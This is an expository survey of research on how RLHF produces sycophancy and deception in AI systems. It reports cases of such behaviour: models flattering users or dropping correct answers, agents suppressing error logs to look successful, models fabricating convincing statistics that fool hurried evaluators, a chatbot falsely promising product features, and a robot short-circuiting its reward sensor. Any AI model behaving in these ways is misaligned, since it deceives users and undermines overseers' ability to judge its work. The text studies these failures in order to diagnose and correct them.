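Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need correcting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised a text more when users said they had written it or liked it. They also often gave up correct answers when users questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

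Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference labels encourage sycophancy by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the annotators also favored truthful replies.

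The researchers then used 266 misconceptions to directly compare answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human labels, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no need to defend them.

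Agreement is often the right response, which complicates the evidence from preference data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is the earlier name of LMArena.

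| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in two of the datasets it is smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters favored agreement most when the user was morally in the wrong. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high (16.3 points versus 7.8), whereas in Anthropic's data it was weaker when the stakes were high (2.9 points versus 12.5).

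Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally like flattery. But even appropriate choices can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators should prefer replies that agree with those users, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general.

Sycophancy has sources other than preference labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training, including raw text predictors, models trained to imitate example answers, models trained on preferences, and released models. The raw models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version did. This behavior therefore seems to start before preference training. AI graders can also add to sycophancy.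 When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on grading rules that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because this effect seemed likely, and randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

### What the reward model learns from biased labels

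A weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or technical jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. Four reward models scored the answers, and three people judged each of 100 sampled pairs per feature. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the padded version higher 60.1% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, their scores contradicted the majority of the human judges in more than half of cases.

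The preferences in the reward models' training data were much weaker. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated positively with reward model scores (+0.36) but slightly negatively with human judges' preferences (−0.12). Some of what looks like human bias in a trained system may therefore arise when the reward model exaggerates a weak association in its training data. However, the reward models favored flattery about as often as people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

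Adding training pairs that label the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the reward models' conflicts with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. This remedy works only for biases the developers already know about.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on Anthropic's dataset changes the features that a reward model rewards. It compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. GPT-4 Turbo marked each reply for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated each feature's "imprint", how many points higher a reply with that feature scores when the other features are the same.

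Training on the additional labels in Anthropic's data raised the imprint of harmlessness, an intended feature, from −0.85 to 2.09 on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2. It reduced the imprint of eloquence, an unintended feature, from 1.40 to 0.81 but did not eliminate it.

In 26% of pairs, the second version still gave the higher score to the reply that annotators had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the second version disagreed with the annotators although the first had agreed. When GPT-4 Turbo favored one reply, it agreed with the annotators in only 34% of the pairs where both versions had disagreed with them, compared with 86% of the pairs where both had agreed. Some of the human labels that both versions contradicted may be wrong, but the models could also share a bias.

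To test the effect of tone, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators dropped from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred reply became less positive and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive. The effect is small, but optimization can amplify it.

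### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward model increases a behavior. They start from the formula for the optimized policy given earlier, writing the factor for each reply y as a weight w(y) and the rescaling as division by Z:

w(y) = e^(η · r(y))

new probability of y = starting probability of y · w(y) / Z

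Here r(y) is the predicted reward, and Z is the average weight of the starting policy's replies.

Let g(y) measure any behavior of interest. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The average of g after training is the starting policy's average of g · w, divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g gives

change in behavior = Cov(g, w) / Z

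The covariance, Cov(g, w), is the average of g · w minus the average of g times the average of w. It is positive if replies that show the behavior tend to have larger weights. The result applies to length or a confident tone as well as agreement, and it doesn't depend on why the reward model favors the behavior.

For a behavior that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

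where p is the share of starting replies that show the behavior, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the others.

Suppose 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with a false belief, and each earns 0.5 more reward than a correction. At η = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, and a correction has a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.19, so the share of agreeing answers rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 points. Stronger optimization raises it much further:

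| Optimization strength η | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that annotators choose the answer that agrees with a false belief 62% of the time. At η = 4, the trained system agrees with the belief more often than that, even though the reward model reproduces the annotators' choices perfectly. Fitting the reward model better would therefore not prevent the problem.

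The starting policy matters too. If 1% of its answers agree with the false belief, the share rises to only 7% at η = 4. A model that already puts high probability on the right answer is therefore relatively well protected.

When optimization is weak, the weight e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, which simplifies the condition:

change ≈ η · p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of corrections)

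Knowing which group has the higher average reward is then enough to predict the direction of the change. In the example, the approximation gives an increase of 10.5 points at η = 1, close to the exact figure of 11.4.

This difference in average reward comes from the labels. If annotators choose an agreeing answer over a particular correction with probability P, the Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap between the two at the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The average of these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction, which Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias, exactly equals the difference in average reward. When the model fits only approximately, a positive bias still guarantees a positive reward difference if it exceeds a bound that depends on the fitting error.

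### Why a majority preference for agreement is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement need not increase even when annotators choose it in most comparisons. Log-odds depend on how decisive each preference is, so a few comparisons in which annotators strongly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they slightly favor it.

Suppose 90% of corrections are curt and 10% are excellent, and agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons with the curt ones and 1% with the excellent ones. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds that an agreeing answer wins are +0.41 against curt corrections and −4.60 against excellent ones. The weighted average is −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward. If 30% of answers agree at the start, training at η = 1 lowers that share to 4%, because the excellent corrections gain so much weight.

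The same win rate and average log-odds can also lead to more agreement. Suppose all corrections are equally good, nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time. Very weak optimization reduces agreement slightly, but at η = 1 the clumsy answers have almost disappeared, the other agreeing answers have become more likely, and agreement has risen to 37%. Average rewards are therefore a poor guide to the effect of strong optimization, which depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers in each group.

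The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the starting policy can write corrections that people like. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, corrections without explanations almost always scored below sycophantic answers, while corrections with explanations usually scored higher. This may also help explain why optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the starting model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes, but biased praise and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

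### Testing the prediction and correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

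They next had a different language model answer each prompt several times and kept the highest-scoring answer. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is not surprising, since both sets of scores came from the same reward model, but it shows that the reward model's tilt toward or against agreement carries over to another model's answers. After reinforcement learning, that other model was also more sycophantic than before, though the researchers report this only for all prompts together.

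The instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agree with the user. Answers written to support the user probably also sound warmer and more certain, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief. The 30% to 40% range is therefore an estimate for these prompts and answers, and many ordinary conversations contain no false belief.

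Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/η) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 at every optimization strength. This cancels the advantage, which prevents agreement from rising above its initial 30% but does not reduce it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that do not increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce.

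They did not train a model with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single value for all prompts. The hardest requirement is a program that detects when a user's belief is false and whether a reply endorses it. If the program misses subtle forms of endorsement, such as selective framing, training will favor those forms.

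Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the replies, because that person may share the misconception. They have not tested this. Comparing Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment can't test it either, because people in both datasets judged replies in conversations they had started.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

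OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift.

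Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

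The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

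OpenAI's two accounts establish what it changed, what it checked and when it reversed the update, but not how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because neither reports a test without those ratings. Shapira and colleagues consider the episode consistent with their theory. Their covariance result would apply if the combined reward scored agreeable replies higher, but OpenAI has not published the scores needed to confirm this. Their analysis of annotators' choices does not apply directly, since a thumbs-up rates a single reply instead of comparing two.

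*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use a sycophantic AI again, even though the conversations made their attitudes more extreme. If ChatGPT's users reacted the same way, a test of whether they liked the update would have favored sycophancy instead of detecting it.

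The role of memory is also uncertain. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Memory could therefore have contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, but these tests can't show whether it did.

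*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, goes further than OpenAI's accounts in its claims about harm to users. It argues that the update made matters much worse for people whose delusions ChatGPT was already reinforcing. Its evidence is anecdotal, and it acknowledges that nobody knows how common such cases are.

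## Annotators who cannot see or check everything

Annotators rewarded a simulated robot hand for only appearing to grasp an object because they could not judge depth well in the flat video. They wanted a grasp and thought they saw one, so they were not careless or biased toward the wrong behavior. More annotators would not have helped, since everyone watching the video would have lacked the same information. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

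Annotators reward behavior based on how it looks to them. This does no harm as long as the best behavior also looks best, but annotators often see only a small part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users rate replies without seeing the online content the model consulted.

### What annotators see and what they believe

Lang and colleagues distinguish what happened, s, from what the annotator observed, o. The annotator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each possible course of events after seeing o, and averages the reward over those possibilities:

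apparent reward of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the total true reward of s. The annotator then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent rewards in place of true ones. Standard RLHF assumes that annotators see everything, so it treats the apparent reward as the true one.

Suppose an AI agent has to install some software, and an annotator sees only the log. An untouched system is worth 0, and a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because people dislike concealment. A clean log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it hid a failure. If the annotator assigns probability h to a hidden failure, the clean log has an apparent reward of −6h.

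At h = 0.5 this is −3, which is better than the −5 for the error message. With the rationality parameter β at 1, the annotator prefers the clean log to the error message 88% of the time, so training favors hiding failures. Training stops rewarding concealment only when h reaches 5/6, meaning that annotators are about 83% sure a clean log conceals a failure.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

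In the full version of the example, the agent first installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The table shows the average true and apparent rewards in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 90%.

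| After installing the drivers | True (1) | Apparent (1) | True (2) | Apparent (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the agent should try to install CUDA and show any errors, but hiding them has the highest apparent reward. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The annotator is now suspicious enough that hiding errors no longer has the highest apparent reward, but the clean log from stopping early also looks to the annotator like a hidden failure. Training therefore favors trying to install CUDA, which will probably fail, because the annotator can see that failure.

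Lang and colleagues define these two problems using two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent reward exceeds the true reward, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each error is zero when the difference goes the other way, and each is averaged over everything the policy does.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent reward.
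- It shows overjustification if it has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true reward.

Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, in this case a higher score. Under this definition, an agent can be deceptive without intent. For example, it could first suppress an error by chance, then do so more often because it was rewarded, without any representation of what the annotator believes.

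Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal under the true objective with one that is optimal under the RLHF objective. If neither policy is optimal under the other's objective, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with apparent rewards, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons.

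The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the apparent reward minus the true reward equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The theorem does not quantify the loss of true reward, which is 0.5 in the first situation and 3.5 in the second. The problem would disappear if annotators knew exactly how often the agent hid its failures and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

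A second example shows that an agent can behave badly whether the annotator is trusting or suspicious. The agent's task is to install NumPy, a Python library, with default settings that report only errors. A clean log may therefore mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. When a simulated annotator was 90% confident that a clean log meant success, the agent skipped the installation. At 10% confidence, the agent installed NumPy but produced a long log. The annotator disliked long logs but had no other evidence that the agent had done the work.

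### What a correct model of the annotator's belief recovers

A learner can interpret annotators' labels better if it has an accurate model of their beliefs. It searches for true rewards that, when averaged under those beliefs, would produce the observed choices. But several sets of rewards may fit the choices equally well.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned on error suppression. If annotators consider the two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two successes, which is 11. The learner could correctly value each at 11, or value the ordinary success at 0 and the one with suppression at 22. The second solution also fits every label, but it would train the agent to suppress errors.

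In general, a change to the rewards doesn't affect the labels if it averages to zero under the annotator's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If there are none, as in the NumPy example, the labels determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant. If there are some, collecting more labels of the same kind can't remove them. A later part of the theory of reward learning covers which additional assumptions could.

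Lang and colleagues tested this on two versions of each example, using a simulated annotator and giving the learner the annotator's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four cases. The learner that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three, but still hid errors in the CUDA case with h at 50%, where ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

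Real learners will never know an annotator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. This guarantee does not extend to cases with ambiguity. In one of their examples, some rewards that fit the labels lead to worse policies than those learned by ignoring the annotator's limited view.

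*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly each one seems to be present, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. The annotator's rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the annotator values the feature. If a learner knows that annotators thought the robot hand was holding the object, it can attribute their approval to holding the object rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

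The clips still have to vary in which features annotators believe are present. If annotators believe that the hand both reached and held the object in every clip, their ratings reveal only the combined value of reaching and holding. A clip in which the hand visibly reaches the object but fails to hold it would help to separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the believed features vary enough across observations to cover every combination possible in the environment.

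Their theory does not require an exact list of the annotator's features. A broader model also works if it can express every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true model could, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but report no experiment to support this.

### Annotators with three minutes

Even when annotators can see all of the material, they can miss errors because they don't have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem.

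People then judged each model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

These people did not supply the training labels. One reading model was trained with a reward model fitted to earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

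RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them more often. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Accepted before RLHF | Accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
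| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Most individual evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. Evaluators also didn't put in less effort. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the version after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated statistics more convincing. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% but often failed the evaluator's first test.

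When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, but it doesn't show that the rewards in ordinary RLHF have the same flaws.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that training had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, so the model answering them usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they had no way to recognize a right answer. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about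 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but cut the text as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. The fall in the original experiment therefore depended on details of the setup besides the missing text.

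Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper did not mention either restriction and presented the training as standard practice. The reading results are better understood as an extreme case. The model couldn't find the answer, the grader used to train it couldn't check the answer, and the model learned to write arguments that fooled hurried readers.

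The programming results are less affected. Training cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubted that it explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluations. Their improved reading model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether those wrong answers became more convincing.

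### Feedback before the outcome is known

Unlike the reading model, a chatbot in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) could have learned to answer truthfully. It advised simulated customers on products and always had the correct specifications, which the customers could not see. A larger language model played the customers and chose the conversation it preferred from each pair before learning whether a purchase met the customer's needs.

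Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if it lacked the feature the customer required, and they scored buying nothing at 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable option. During training, customers became more satisfied while their average score fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models had that resolution, when none did.

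The researchers then simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the customer before asking for feedback. Satisfaction and the true score rose together, because false promises no longer improved the feedback when customers knew what they had received. The chatbot trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. However, most of the evidence comes from simulated customers, and the method requires a simulator that can predict the consequences of following the advice.

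### Agents whose records are too long to read

Lang and colleagues used the hidden error message in their example to represent logs with thousands of lines, and people now routinely deal with such records. In a study for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing AI agents' research, 28 runs contained an average of 170 artifacts each, many of them retrieved literature.

People can miss important changes even when they have a complete record. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, deliberately made 500 changes to software that contradicted its documentation but still passed all its existing tests. One change replaced exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, which alters what an evaluation score measures. A reward based on the existing tests would be the same with or without these changes, so checkable rewards can fail to reflect important changes, just as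 human annotators can overlook them. The researchers also collected real coding sessions in which users later objected to a decision that was already visible in the record.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check the work of an agent that browses the web. Their three studies had twelve participants each. In the first, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

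The second study compared summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Training an agent on such judgments would reward it for steps that look sensible even when the result is wrong, but none of these studies did this.

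For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

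## What cannot be recovered from unreliable feedback without assumptions

The corrections described so far all need information that the labels don't contain, such as the flip rate, what annotators believed about events they couldn't see, or whether most annotators are usually right. Two impossibility results show why they can't avoid assumptions of this kind.

An annotator who keeps choosing the longer answer may value length and judge it well, or may dislike length and always pick the opposite of what they want. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so a learner that allows for both can't determine which is right, however many labels it collects.

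### A goal and its mirror image

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the first result for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only a reading that may differ from it. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than it would by following the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards.

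In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.9 while the robot bakes cakes. The shower may really be worth 0 and baking 0.9, or the shower may really be worth 1 and baking only 0.1. The second possibility replaces every true reward r in the first with 1 − r and changes the sensor's errors to match. The readings are identical, so the robot will behave the same way in both cases. The table shows what it earns over 100 steps.

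| What the robot does | True reward if the shower reading is wrong | True reward if the baking reading is wrong | Larger of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bakes | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Splits its time equally | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Always showers | 0 | 100 | 90 |

No policy can get the larger regret below 45, which is half the maximum. The general proof uses the same pairing. Suppose a policy earns a total of G over t steps in one world, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. In the mirror world the policy earns t − G, and the best possible total is t − m. The two regrets are

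regret in the first world = M − G

regret in the mirror world = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. M − m is the largest regret any policy can have in the first world. If we take the first world to be the one where M − m is largest, then every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising. If every kind of error is possible, the readings have no connection to the truth. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who proposes a remedy must state what connection they assume.

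### Why simpler explanations do not help

The second result concerns people whose goals and mistakes are both unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner that turns it into behavior and includes the person's biases. They assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Even then, any reward function is possible, because some planner would turn it into the same behavior.

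Scientists often face many explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person has no goals and just behaves this way.
- The person's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing, and they succeed perfectly.
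- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails perfectly.

These explanations are short because each consists of a description of the behavior plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running any explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the behavior. A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

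Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program and leaves the behavior unchanged. This is proven, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational.

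People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. RLHF makes one such assumption when it uses the Bradley-Terry model with a positive β, namely that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the possibility that people want the opposite of what they choose, but wherever most annotators favor the worse answer, the learner will treat their mistake as their goal.

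### Limits on corruption and feedback from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues look for weaker assumptions that would make their problem solvable, and begin with two. The first is that the designers have made certain states safe, meaning that the readings there are known to be correct, as when a robot is back in the laboratory. The second is that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They reject the seemingly natural alternative that every reading is slightly off, because the corrupt readings in their examples are wildly wrong.

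Even with these limits, an agent that treats the readings as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward can do badly. After seeing every reading, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs. If two states may be corrupt, the state it chooses could have the lowest true reward while another has the highest. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in reward at every step.

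The robot can get a reading about the shower only in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward as long as feedback about every state is available either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. With at most two corrupt states, five are enough, because the feedback from at least three of them is correct and forms a majority.

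Ordinary reinforcement learning can meet this condition only if nothing is corrupt. Careful human evaluations made in a safe place can meet it, as can stories that describe many situations. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

Decoupling helps when the error depends on where the agent is, but not when it depends on what people are judging. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that robots belong in the shower, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. Likewise, five annotators fooled by the same flat video of a robot hand would provide no more evidence than one. Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality and misjudgment probably need different assumptions.

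### Choosing at random among good options

When no outside feedback is available, an agent can protect itself by optimizing less. In quantilization, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, the agent chooses at random among all the options that score above a threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If corrupt states are rare and good states are common, it will probably choose a good state.

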